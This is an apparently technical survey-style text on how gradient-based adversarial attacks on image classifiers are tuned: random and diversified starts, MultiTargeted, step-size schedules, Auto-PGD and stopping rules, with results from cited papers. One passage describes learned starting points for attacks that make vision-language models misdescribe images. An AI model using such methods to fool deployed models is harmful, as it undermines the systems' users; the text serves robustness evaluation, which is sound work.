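The margin loss is the larger of the two wrong classes' margins. In the right half of the range, the first wrong class has the larger margin, so PGD started there climbs to x = 1, where the loss is +0.1 and the classifier is wrong. PGD started in the left half climbs to x = −1, where the loss is −0.1 and the classifier is still correct. One random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two independent starts succeeds with probability 0.75.

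The odds can be far worse with thousands of pixels, because random noise hardly changes the logits. Suppose a logit has the same absolute slope g for each of n pixel values. Uniform noise changes each value by a random amount with standard deviation ε/√3, and the effects mostly cancel, so the logit changes by about gε√(n/3). The best allowed change moves every value by ε in the direction that helps the attack, which changes the logit by gεn. The change from noise is therefore about 1/√(3n) of the best change, or 1/96 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

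Suppose a linear network has two wrong classes, A and B. At the original image, A's logit is 1 below the true class's and can rise by at most 0.9 relative to it. B's logit is 2 below but can rise by 2.2. Random noise shifts these gaps by only about 0.01 and 0.02, so A's logit is higher than B's at essentially every random start. If the pixel changes that help A have little effect on B, PGD on the margin loss always moves toward A and ends at a loss of −0.1. It never finds the adversarial examples for B, where the loss would reach +0.2. All the runs end at the same loss, so tightly clustered losses don't prove that a search has found the highest possible loss.

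MultiTargeted, a method from Gowal and colleagues, does a separate run for each wrong class. The run for wrong class t maximises the logit difference z_t − z_y, where y is the true class, and the method keeps the best result over all t. In the example, the run for B finds the adversarial example from any starting point.

For any network, the margin loss is the largest of the logit differences, so its maximum over the allowed set is the largest of their separate maxima. MultiTargeted relies on this identity. If the network is linear throughout a convex allowed set, PGD can reliably find each separate maximum, because a linear function on a convex set has no local maxima lower than the global maximum. Gowal and colleagues proved that, under this condition, MultiTargeted finds an optimal point with C − 1 runs, where C is the number of classes.

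The guarantee does not extend to real networks, which are only approximately linear within the box. It also requires a convex allowed set. Gowal and colleagues drew two non-convex sets for nearly identical linear problems, and ordinary PGD was more likely to succeed on one and MultiTargeted on the other. The number of runs also grows with the number of classes. The ImageNet photograph data set has 1,000 classes, so a complete search needs 999 runs per image. For such data sets the method can aim only at the few most likely wrong classes, which gives up the guarantee even for a linear network.

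The experiments fit this account. On four CIFAR-10 networks, ordinary PGD stopped improving as Gowal and colleagues added restarts, and MultiTargeted did better with one run per class than ordinary PGD did with hundreds of restarts. When each method used 180,000 gradient steps per image, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 44.51% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 44.05% under MultiTargeted. For a network trained with a different training method, TRADES, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. Like ordinary PGD, MultiTargeted uses only gradients, so the original conjecture is wrong if even half a point counts as "much better". It is still a good rough guide to those two networks.

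The choice mattered more for comparing networks on ImageNet. A network with added "denoising" blocks differed in robustness from the same network without them when measured with ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust when measured with MultiTargeted.

On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, ordinary PGD was instead the stronger attack. With 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps each, it lowered accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. That network is much less linear within the allowed perturbations, where ε is 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Each logit difference therefore has several peaks, and attacking even one class requires many starts. Gowal and colleagues tested this explanation by training a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly. On that network, MultiTargeted was again stronger, lowering accuracy to 73.56%, compared with 74.13% for ordinary PGD.

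### Spreading the starts out in the network's outputs

MultiTargeted changes the objective from run to run. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, keep the objective and change the start. Their method, output-diversified initialisation, begins at a uniform random point, draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, and takes a few sign steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits:

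x(t+1) = P(x(t) + η sign(∇(w·z(x(t))))).

Here w is the vector of weights, z is the vector of logits, and η is the step size, usually ε. Ordinary PGD begins after two such steps. Each restart draws new weights, so one start might favour cats over trucks and the next trucks over cats. This can raise a class's logit above those of other classes when random noise would not have.

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starts was 0.38 for uniform noise and 6.41 for the method that takes two extra steps using random weights. Two steps of ordinary PGD after uniform noise gave 0.43, so the difference comes from the random weights and not simply from the extra steps.

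To keep the number of steps equal on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD took 20 steps per run, and the diversified version took 2 diversifying steps and 18 ordinary ones. Each had 20 restarts. Accuracy under attack was 46.06% with ordinary PGD and 44.45% with the diversified version. On an ImageNet network the figures were 43.5% and 42.3%, and on MNIST the gap was smaller, at 90.31% and 90.21%. With some tuning, the diversified version reached 44.00% on CIFAR-10 using 3,000 gradient steps per image, whereas MultiTargeted, combined with runs on the margin loss, had needed 200,000 to reach 44.03%.

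Tashiro and colleagues suggest that MNIST gained least from diversified starts because its network is less non-linear. But Gowal and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 networks were the ones closer to linear around test images. A more likely reason is that uniform starts on a nearly linear network keep leading toward the same class, so a diversified start has more to gain there.

The largest gains were on six other CIFAR-10 defences. Going from a single run to 20 uniform restarts lowered their measured accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and replacing the uniform starts with diversified ones lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points. The ranking under uniform restarts had looked stable but was wrong. With diversified starts, one defence dropped from third place to last as its measured accuracy fell from 56.49% to 39.52%, and the top two swapped places.

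A single diversified start can be worse than a single uniform one, because its random weights may push it towards the true class or towards a wrong class that the attack is unlikely to reach. The method helps when the attack is restarted several times. Its settings matter little, since varying the number of diversifying steps from 2 to 16, along with their size, changed mean accuracy by at most 0.05 points.

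The update rule can also add variety. The method in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) mixes earlier directions into each step. It did about as well in one 500-step run from a fixed start as in five random restarts of 100 steps each.

### Reusing what worked on other images

Choosing weights at random makes no use of what earlier attacks on the same network have revealed. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recorded which weights had led to adversarial examples on 11 defended networks. The successful weights were not uniformly distributed, and each network had its own bias. On some networks, the successful weights for the true class were positive on average, although the weight is usually expected to be negative for the true class and positive for the class that the network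 ends up predicting. Liu, Cheng and colleagues attribute the positive average to gradient masking.

The adaptive initialisation uses these biases. The first restart draws weights at random, and the method then adds up, across all images, the weights that worked. If the total for an image's true class is negative, later restarts draw that class's weight from −0.5 to 0.1, and if it is positive, from −0.1 to 0.5. One randomly chosen wrong class gets a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, whichever matches the sign of its total. The remaining weights stay random. The result for one image can therefore depend on which other images the tester attacked alongside it.

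With five restarts of 30 steps, adaptive starts gave lower measured accuracy than output-diversified starts on all 11 networks, by 0.10 to 2.51 percentage points. Reversing the adaptive directions made the attack weaker than using random directions on every network. On one network, accuracy rose from 9.99% to 24.82%, so a bad start can weaken the attack more than a good one strengthens it.

Liu and colleagues also ran uniform and output-diversified starts on dozens of networks, with four restarts of 25 steps. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the CIFAR-10 networks, each named after its training method. The last column gives results for their full method, which combines adaptive starts with longer runs and gradually drops the images that look hardest to attack.

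| Training method | Uniform starts | Output-diversified starts | Full adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 60.55% | 60.23% | 59.98% |
| TRADES | 54.02% | 53.31% | 53.01% |
| Feature Scatter | 54.63% | 42.91% | 36.31% |
| Interpolation | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.21% |
| Regularization | 52.77% | 19.73% | 0.89% |

The choice of start hardly affects the results for the first two networks, but it determines whether the others look robust. Uniform starts would place Interpolation almost 13 points above TRADES, when it is actually about 17 points below. Since a tester cannot know in advance which kind of network is being tested, agreement between uniform restarts is weak evidence that a search has succeeded.

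The full method scored on average 0.1 points lower than AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and used about a tenth of the forward passes. Part of that reduction comes from dropping difficult images, so it is not due to the starting points alone.

A search can also start from its own earlier results on the same input. The entry in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025) ran 20 searches in parallel over 150 rounds. In each round, eight of them started from random mixtures of the original data and the best inputs found so far. These runs are not independent, so the restart formula does not apply to them.

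### Learned starts

A neural network can also learn to propose the starting point. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained one on 50,400 pairs of images. Given a source image and a target image, it outputs a small change to the source that makes several image encoders represent it like the target. A gradient search then refines this change while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. The result counted as a success when separate vision-language models, whose gradients the search never used, described the altered source much as they described the target.

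Using their strongest search method, Shahgir and colleagues succeeded 63.4% of the time with 50 steps from learned starts and 61.6% of the time with 300 steps from random starts. The learned starts alone, with no gradient steps, succeeded 53.4% of the time. Learned starts led random ones by 7.4 points when both ran for 300 steps, and by 3.4 points at 600 steps (70.2% against 66.8%). Part of the advantage therefore disappears in longer runs, but 600 steps are too few to show whether the rest would last. The researchers measured success on other models, so the learned starts may also help by producing changes that transfer better, rather than by reaching higher values of the objective.

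The benefit carried over to image classes that the generator had never seen, but not to a different allowed set. On the unseen classes, success after 300 steps rose from 58.8% to 66.6%. Outputs from a generator trained for ε = 16/255, shrunk or clipped to fit ε = 8/255, succeeded alone at most 5.3% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a generator trained for ε = 8/255.

A network that generates starting points may be learning something quite simple. *PrivMark* (2026), which alters images to stop vision-language models from revealing private information, uses such a network. Starting from the unaltered image instead, with the same amount of computation, lowered its measures of success by 4 to 8 percentage points. But 93.6% of the energy in the learned starts lay along a single direction shared by all images. The paper therefore recommends dropping the generator and starting every search from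 one fixed perturbation.

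## How step size changes the result, and how it can be set automatically

Wherever a run starts, its step size limits how far it can move and how closely it can approach a peak. Steps that are too small may leave it short of the best allowed inputs, and steps that are too large may overshoot them. No single step size works best for every network, so several methods change it during the run or tune it to the network beforehand.

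### Steps too small to reach the boundary

A sign step moves each pixel by α, so T steps move it by at most αT. From the original image, a pixel can reach the limit of its allowed range only if αT is at least ε. From a random start, it may have to cross the whole range, which requires αT to be at least 2ε.

Kurakin and colleagues took ten steps of one level each, with ε at eight levels. That is enough for every pixel to reach its limit from the original image, but not from a random start. A pixel that starts at random is 0 to 16 levels from the limit it needs to reach, so ten steps are enough for only about 62.5% of pixels, even if no pixel ever moves in the wrong direction.

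A shortfall like this can make PGD look weaker than a single step. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network that sorts network traffic into normal and malicious. They had scaled every input feature to a standard deviation of 1, and they tried ten values of ε from 0 to 0.30. Averaged over that range, the network's accuracy was 0.713 under the single-step fast gradient sign method. PGD took ten steps, with these results:

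| Step size | Farthest a feature can move | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD was stronger than the single-step attack only at the two step sizes that let a feature reach its limit for every ε. In an earlier study, the same researchers used a step size of 0.01 and found that PGD was weaker than the single-step attack on both this data set and a data set of phishing websites.

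Ten steps of 0.01 cover only 0.10, not the full range at ε = 0.30 as Rajhans and Khawarev write. They attribute the shortfall to clipping at small values of ε, but it occurs at the larger values, where a run from the original input never gets far enough for clipping to matter. The same arithmetic applies to images, although they call the effect specific to standardised tabular data. Their recommended step size, ε/T, is just large enough for a feature to reach its limit, so a feature that takes even one step in the wrong direction will end up short.

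### Perturbations confined to a subspace

Some experiments let the input change only within a randomly chosen subspace, for example by varying 100 random pixel values and fixing the rest. These experiments show how an attack's success depends on the number of free directions. The step size needed to reach the boundary can also depend on that number.

One rough way to choose the step size is to treat the gradients at successive steps as unrelated, which makes the run a random walk. This is a cautious assumption, because real gradients usually agree to some extent from step to step. In a Euclidean ball, T independent steps of length α give an expected squared distance of α²T from the starting point. Setting this equal to ε² gives α = ε/√T in any dimension. For 16 steps, this is ε/4, four times as large as ε/T.

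With sign steps in a box, each coordinate's total change is a sum of T random choices between +α and −α, which has a standard deviation of α√T. Among d coordinates, the largest change is about α√T·q, where q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/d. For the largest change to reach ε, the step size must be about

α = ε / (q√T).

An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which gives q = 4.36. For a subspace of 100 values, q is 2.33. With 16 steps, the formula gives step sizes of 0.057ε for the whole image and 0.107ε for the subspace. If a researcher used 0.057ε for both, the largest change in the subspace would be only about 0.53ε. The attack would then look less successful in the subspace partly because it had not used the full range it was allowed.

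The formula still sets a weak requirement, because it brings only the largest change to the boundary, whereas the sign steps in Yang and colleagues' experiment took most pixels there. Doubling the calculated step size is a simple precaution.

Raw gradient steps would need a further correction. Projecting the gradient onto a random 100-dimensional subspace of the 150,528-dimensional input space preserves about 1/39 of its length on average, so a raw step would shrink by the same factor. Sign steps and steps that divide the gradient by its length do not have this problem.

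### Steps too large to settle

A sign step of size 2ε moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one of its limits, wherever it started in the box. If every pixel has a non-zero gradient, each new iterate is the original image plus ε times the sign of the current gradient. Each new iterate is therefore a corner of the box, and the run skips inputs with pixels between their limits. A large step can also move a run into another basin of attraction, as in the two-peak example.

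Suppose the loss depends on one pixel and peaks when that pixel's change is 0.3ε. With a step size of α = 2ε, the pixel's change alternates between ε and −ε, and the closer of these is 0.7ε from the peak. With α = ε/4 and a start at the original value, it alternates between 0.25ε and 0.5ε, and the closer is 0.05ε from the peak.

Similar cycles occur in full-size networks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), Doldo, Everett and colleagues ran PGD with fixed sign steps of ε/4. Runs that failed to find an adversarial example often ended in a loop. On one CIFAR-10 network, one run began alternating between two inputs after 845 steps, and another began cycling through four inputs after 934. Plain PGD computes each step from the current input alone, so once it returns to an earlier input, it repeats the same steps forever.

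In one such loop, a cycle between two inputs, they measured a cosine similarity between successive vectors of gradient signs that settled near 0.7. For vectors of +1s and −1s, the cosine is 1 minus twice the share of entries that differ, so about 15% of pixels reversed direction at every step. The other 85% had the same gradient sign each time, so they must already have been at their limits, or they would have kept moving and broken the loop.

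Doldo and colleagues saw these loops only on the boundary of the box. Smaller steps would let a run settle closer to a nearby peak, but the researchers point out that this might lower the network's confidence without changing its predicted label.

### Shrinking the steps

A step size that starts large and shrinks can help a run cross the box early and settle later. The step sizes must then add up to at least 2ε for the run to be able to cross the full width of the box.

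A cosine schedule multiplies the initial step size α₀ by (1 + cos(πt/T))/2 at step t, so the step size falls smoothly towards zero and averages about half of α₀. To cross the box in 100 steps, α₀ must be at least about 0.04ε, compared with 0.02ε for a fixed step. A schedule that multiplies the step size by 0.9 after every step can never move a pixel more than 10α₀ in total, so crossing the box requires an α₀ of at least 0.2ε, however many steps are run.

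Other methods adjust the step size for each pixel separately. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that the sign step already does this crudely. It equals a raw gradient step with step size α/|gᵢ| for pixel i, where gᵢ is the pixel's current gradient. Because this step size depends only on the current gradient, the method may fail to converge even on a convex problem. The paper builds on AdaGrad, an optimiser that divides each pixel's gradient by the square root of the sum of its squared gradients so far. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same magnitude, its steps are α, α/√2, α/√3 and so on, so any oscillation shrinks. But 100 such steps in one direction cover only 18.6α, compared with 100α for sign steps.

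Adam, a popular optimiser for training networks, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. A pixel with a constant gradient moves by about the step size α at each step, as it would with sign steps. If the gradient alternates between +g and −g, its running average nearly cancels. With the common setting that keeps 90% of the old gradient average at each step, the pixel then moves by only about 5% of α per step.

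*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, lists methods built on Adam and the related optimisers Nadam and AdaBelief. Some are designed to fool networks other than the one that supplies the gradients. The survey notes that success on other networks tends to fall as an attack takes more steps, so an optimiser that reaches a higher loss on one network is not necessarily better at fooling others.

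The measured differences between optimisers are often small once each is well tuned. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) studied a search related to PGD that looks for the smallest ε at which an adversarial example exists. The search shrinks the box when the current input is adversarial and enlarges it when it is not. On one CIFAR-10 network, the median change needed was 12.3 brightness levels with gradient descent under either of two schedules, and also with AdaMax, a variant of Adam. The choice mattered more on one ImageNet network, where the three best configurations, all using the same loss, had medians of 3.2 levels with AdaMax, 3.4 with Adam and 4.0 with gradient descent.

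A step size that suits one update rule may be far too large or too small for another. A sign step of size α on an image with n values has Euclidean length α√n, or about 55α for CIFAR-10. For a Euclidean ball, implementations usually divide the gradient by its length, so a step has length α. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses both rules, plus a third for an allowed set that limits the sum of the absolute changes, in which each step changes only the k values with the largest gradients.

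### Random step sizes

Random step sizes can also let a run escape a cycle. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws a separate step size for each pixel at every iteration, uniformly between 0 and 2a. The average step size is a, so a pixel with a steady gradient travels about as far as it would with fixed steps of size a. But a pixel that moves forward and then back is unlikely to land where it started.

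Chiang and colleagues tested the method on the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues:

| Data set and number of steps | Accuracy under fixed steps | Accuracy under random steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 steps | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 steps | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST, 100 steps | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 500 steps | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the advantage of random steps was 1.12 percentage points after 20 steps but 0.09 after 100. On MNIST, it stayed close to 0.9 points. In Chiang and colleagues' plots of accuracy against the number of steps, the advantage grows with longer runs on both data sets, but the CIFAR-10 figures in the table show it shrinking.

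Part of the gap at 20 steps may come from a poorly chosen fixed step size. The baseline used the settings of Mądry and colleagues, and Chiang and colleagues found that tuning the fixed step size made ordinary PGD stronger on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, however, random step sizes beat every fixed step size they tried in 40-step runs, whatever the average size of the random steps.

### Auto-PGD

Schedules and random steps still require someone to choose the initial or average step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which removes this choice. Once the loss and the allowed set are fixed, the user sets only the number of iterations, N. When the allowed set is a box, the method works as follows.

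1. Take one ordinary sign step of size α = 2ε.
2. At each later iteration, compute where an ordinary PGD step would lead, z(t+1) = P(x(t) + α g(t)). Then combine 75% of that move with 25% of the previous one:
   x(t+1) = P(x(t) + 0.75(z(t+1) − x(t)) + 0.25(x(t) − x(t−1))).
3. Keep a record of the input with the highest objective so far.
4. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, halve α if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left α unchanged and the best objective has not improved since then.
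5. After halving α, continue from the best input found so far.
6. After N iterations, return the best input.

The momentum term, which is the 25% share of the previous move, matters most early in the run, when steps are large. If a pixel's gradient changes sign at every iteration while α is 2ε, the pixel would swing between ε and −ε under plain PGD, but under this update it settles into a swing between about 0.43ε and −0.43ε.

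The checkpoints come from a sequence of fractions p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, which starts with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22 and continues as

p(j+1) = p(j) + max(p(j) − p(j−1) − 0.03, 0.06).

Checkpoint j falls at iteration p(j)·N, rounded up. For N = 100, the first interval is 22 iterations long, and each later interval is three iterations shorter than the last, down to a minimum of six. The checkpoints are therefore at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If Auto-PGD halves the step size at all of them, α ends at ε/128, which is one sixteenth of a brightness level when ε = 8/255.

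The two tests for halving the step size α detect different problems. At iteration 22, Auto-PGD halves α if no more than 16 of the 22 steps raised the objective. This test detects a run that alternates between two inputs, because the objective can rise on only half of its steps. But a run could also cycle through four inputs, with the objective rising on three steps out of every four. The test for a new best value detects this case. It does not apply straight after a halving, so each new step size is used for at least one full interval.

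The value of N affects the whole path. With N = 1,000, Auto-PGD can first halve the step size at iteration 220, so it keeps its largest step size ten times as long as with N = 100. Croce and Hein found that runs with larger budgets raised the loss more slowly but ended higher. Stopping a 1,000-iteration run after 100 iterations will therefore often give a worse result than running Auto-PGD with N = 100.

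### Auto-PGD compared with fixed steps

Croce and Hein first tested Auto-PGD on four networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. For comparison, they ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. At every step size, PGD with momentum levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached.

The larger comparison tested Auto-PGD against six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 networks from published defences. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without Auto-PGD's momentum term. Every method ran for 100 iterations from each of five starts. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did at least as well as the best of the six versions on 32 networks, including two ties. It beat the best version on 37 networks with the margin loss and on 35 with a rescaled margin loss. Comparing against the best version is a demanding standard because a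 tester would not know in advance which one would do best on a given network.

The best single fixed version on average used momentum with a step size of ε/4. With cross-entropy, it gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD. The figures were 50.42% and 49.46% with the margin loss, and 50.47% and 48.53% with the rescaled margin loss.

For most networks, the difference was smaller than these averages. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD's median advantage over that fixed version was only 0.25 percentage points. The advantages across all 43 networks add up to 36 points, and six networks account for 26 of them.

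The table shows robust accuracy with cross-entropy for seven of the networks, each named after its authors or its training method. The fixed-step columns are for PGD without momentum.

| Network | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 89.40% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 55.24% | 56.24% | 55.08% |
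| Free adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| Hidden-space restriction, CIFAR-10 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Feature Scatter, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |

For the first three networks, any reasonable step size gives nearly the same result. The smallest fixed step works best on the network with free adversarial training, and the largest works best by a wide margin on the last three. Someone who chose ε/4 after testing the first three networks would overestimate the robustness of Feature Scatter by at least 9 points.

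Momentum by itself made little difference at a step size of ε/4. It lowered accuracy by 0.02 points on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and by 0.59 points on their MNIST network. With steps of 2ε, it lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network from 46.46% to 44.99%, which is consistent with momentum damping the swings that large steps cause.

Auto-PGD did worse than the best fixed-step version on 11 networks. On five of these, the difference was less than 0.1 points. On the other six, which include Feature Scatter and Interpolation, it was between 2 and 7 points, and the best fixed-step version was plain PGD with steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences cause gradient masking, which makes gradients a poor guide to where the loss is high. PGD with very large steps then acts as a partly random search through the corners of the box. Auto-PGD starts the same way, but it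 halves its step size when progress stalls and eventually takes small steps that depend on the gradient being informative.

Large steps only partly make up for the misleading loss on such networks, and even the best step size falls far short. The AutoAttack ensemble lowered the accuracy of Feature Scatter to 36.64%, more than 20 points below the lowest accuracy in the table.

### A dispute about fixed steps

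Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is the stronger attack. They compared one 500-step run of PGD at a fixed step size of ε/4 with Auto-PGD, which also had 500 iterations per image, on seven networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. PGD with fixed steps reduced accuracy more than Auto-PGD on five of the seven networks, by as much as 11.5 points.

The Auto-PGD figures from Doldo and colleagues may be unreliable. Croce and Hein had tested one of the same networks, by Carmon and colleagues, with the same ε and number of iterations. The two papers report similar accuracies under fixed-step PGD, 62.02% and 61.86%, but for Auto-PGD, Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% and Croce and Hein report 61.47%. This gap more likely comes from a problem with how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD than from a weakness in the method.

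Doldo and colleagues' stronger objection is that, in the original comparison, fixed-step runs that had fallen into a cycle kept using iterations that could have gone to a new start. When they restarted such runs at random points, accuracy fell by up to 0.34 points compared with a single run. That is slightly more than Auto-PGD's median advantage over the best single fixed version, so a well-run fixed-step search may do about as well as Auto-PGD on many networks.

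### Later ways of choosing the step size

The exact values of Auto-PGD's internal settings, such as the checkpoint fractions, seem to matter little. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used an automatic tuning program to look for better checkpoints for an attack that controls its step size in a similar way. The new settings replaced 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 in the rule above with 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints then fall at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the first possible halving comes almost twice as late. Across five networks and two losses, measured accuracy changed by at most 0.21 points.

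Another approach calculates the step size from the curvature of the loss. *SORA* (2026) does this for adversarial training with single-step attacks. Along a given direction, it approximates the change in loss from a step of size α as

sα − cα²/2,

where s is the slope at the starting point and c is the rate at which the slope falls. This expression is highest at α = s/c. If s is 2 and c is 50, the best step size is 0.04, and if the loss curves ten times as sharply, it is 0.004. If the slope does not fall at all, the approximation has no peak and the largest allowed step is best. Measuring c would normally require an extra gradient calculation. SORA avoids most of this cost by using a step size that lags behind the current state of training.

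Mura and colleagues instead tuned the whole attack to each network. They used Bayesian optimisation to choose settings for each of 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and schedule. This method tries some settings, fits a statistical model to predict how well others would work, and uses the predictions to choose what to try next. They ran 32 trials per combination, aiming to minimise the median change to the input needed to fool the network.

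The tuned step sizes varied widely. On six of nine CIFAR-10 networks, the best combination was gradient descent with a cosine schedule and the rescaled margin loss, but its initial step size ranged from 0.053 to 0.299 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or 1.7 to 9.5 times the usual ε of 8/255. For two of the other CIFAR-10 networks, the tuned step size was 8/255, the smallest value allowed. For one ImageNet network, it was 10, the largest allowed. Better values may lie outside this range.

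Tuning clearly improved their attack. On all 12 networks, the best tuned configuration brought measured accuracy 1.9 to 3.9 points lower than the default settings did, although some of this came from changing the loss. The advantage over Auto-PGD is less certain. Mura and colleagues report that their attack was 0.1 to 1.4 points stronger than Auto-PGD on 10 of the 12 networks, but for the CIFAR-10 networks they chose the best of three tuned configurations after seeing the test results. The configuration that the tuning had ranked first beat the better of two Auto-PGD versions on four of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, tied on one and lost on four. The tests used only 1,000 images, so a difference of 0.1 points corresponds to one image.

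Tuning also takes time. For one combination of loss, optimiser and schedule, the 32 trials took 263 seconds on a batch of 128 images, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack. At that rate, tuning all 12 combinations would take about 53 minutes for each new network. The extra computation also makes tuned and untuned attacks harder to compare fairly. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations, gives every attack the same maximum number of passes through the network.

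Auto-PGD needs no such preparation and was still in common use in 2026. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* uses it to generate training examples, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it as part of AutoAttack to test a new defence.

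## How the number of iterations and the stopping rule change the result

With the starting point and step size fixed, a tester still has to decide when to stop a run and which iterate to return. A run that ends without an adversarial example may have been too short, in which case more iterations would help, or it may have settled at a low local maximum or entered a cycle, in which case they would not.

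### Why a flat loss curve is not enough

The loss can look level in all of these cases. The table shows this for the two-peak example, L(x) = −(x² − 1)² + 0.3x, where a positive value means the network misclassifies the input.

| Run | Loss at successive steps | Cause | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start 0, gradient steps with α = 0.05, steps 0 to 2 | −1.000, −0.995, −0.988 | Small slope near the valley bottom | L becomes positive at step 15 |
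| Start −0.5, gradient steps with α = 0.05, steps 18 to 20 | −0.294, −0.294, −0.294 | Settled at the lower peak | None |
| Start −0.5, sign steps of 0.15, steps 3 to 5 | −0.295, −0.374, −0.295 | Cycle around the lower peak | None |

When a run cycles, its loss zigzags, but testers usually plot the average loss over many images. That average stays level if about half of the runs are at the higher point of their cycle at any given step.

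Croce and Hein found that the loss of fixed-step PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are very small, and that very small steps did not give better results. They concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

### Choosing when to stop

The simplest rule is a fixed number of steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking this number by doubling it and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports accuracy at several run lengths for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a penalty on large logits:

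| PGD steps | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

A 20-step attack fails the doubling test by 4.4 percentage points. The total drop is 8.8 points, though the paper describes the effect of more steps as small. The curve is much flatter after 100 steps, but this does not prove that the remaining accuracy is real. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that this kind of training, logit pairing, can make gradient searches harder without making the network robust. It recommends trying many combinations of PGD settings and many random restarts.

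A robustness test can stop at the first adversarial example, because further steps cannot change the result. On 12 defended networks, Doldo and colleagues found that the median successful run needed two or three steps. Stopping at the first adversarial example does not suit a search for the highest loss, since that example may barely cross the boundary between two labels.

Stopping at the first success does not reduce the number of iterations for images on which the attack never succeeds. On one ImageNet network, these images accounted for more than 99% of the 29.1 million iterations in a test with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Doldo and colleagues therefore also stopped a run when it returned to an earlier iterate, which they detected by storing a short numerical fingerprint of each iterate and checking for repeats. The added stopping rule reduced the total to 2.7 million iterations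 and left the measured accuracy unchanged. Across the 12 networks, the reduction ranged from 1.7% to 96.4%. It was below 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks, where most of the unsuccessful runs did not repeat an iterate within 1,000 steps.

If a run returns to an input it has already visited without finding an adversarial example, it will never find one, provided that each step depends only on the current input. Momentum, random step sizes and shrinking steps all break this condition. A run from another starting point may still find an adversarial example.

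Another rule stops a run when its loss has not improved recently. In the two-peak example, requiring each step to gain at least 0.01 would stop the run that starts at 0 after one step, although the higher peak lies ahead. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead compares recent progress with the run's total progress, and treats a run as unfinished if its best loss improved over the last ten steps by at least 1% of the full range of the best-loss curve.

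### Returning the best iterate

A run can reach an adversarial example and then move away from it. In the two-peak example, sign steps of 0.15 starting from 0.5 eventually alternate between 0.95, where L is 0.275, and 1.10, where L is 0.286. If the network misclassified only inputs with L above 0.28, a program that returned the last iterate would report success after 10 steps and failure after 11.

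Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD implementations of four widely used software libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. They fix it by keeping the best iterate from the whole run. This adds little computation, because calculating the gradient at each iterate already produces its logits. Only the final iterate needs an extra pass through the network.

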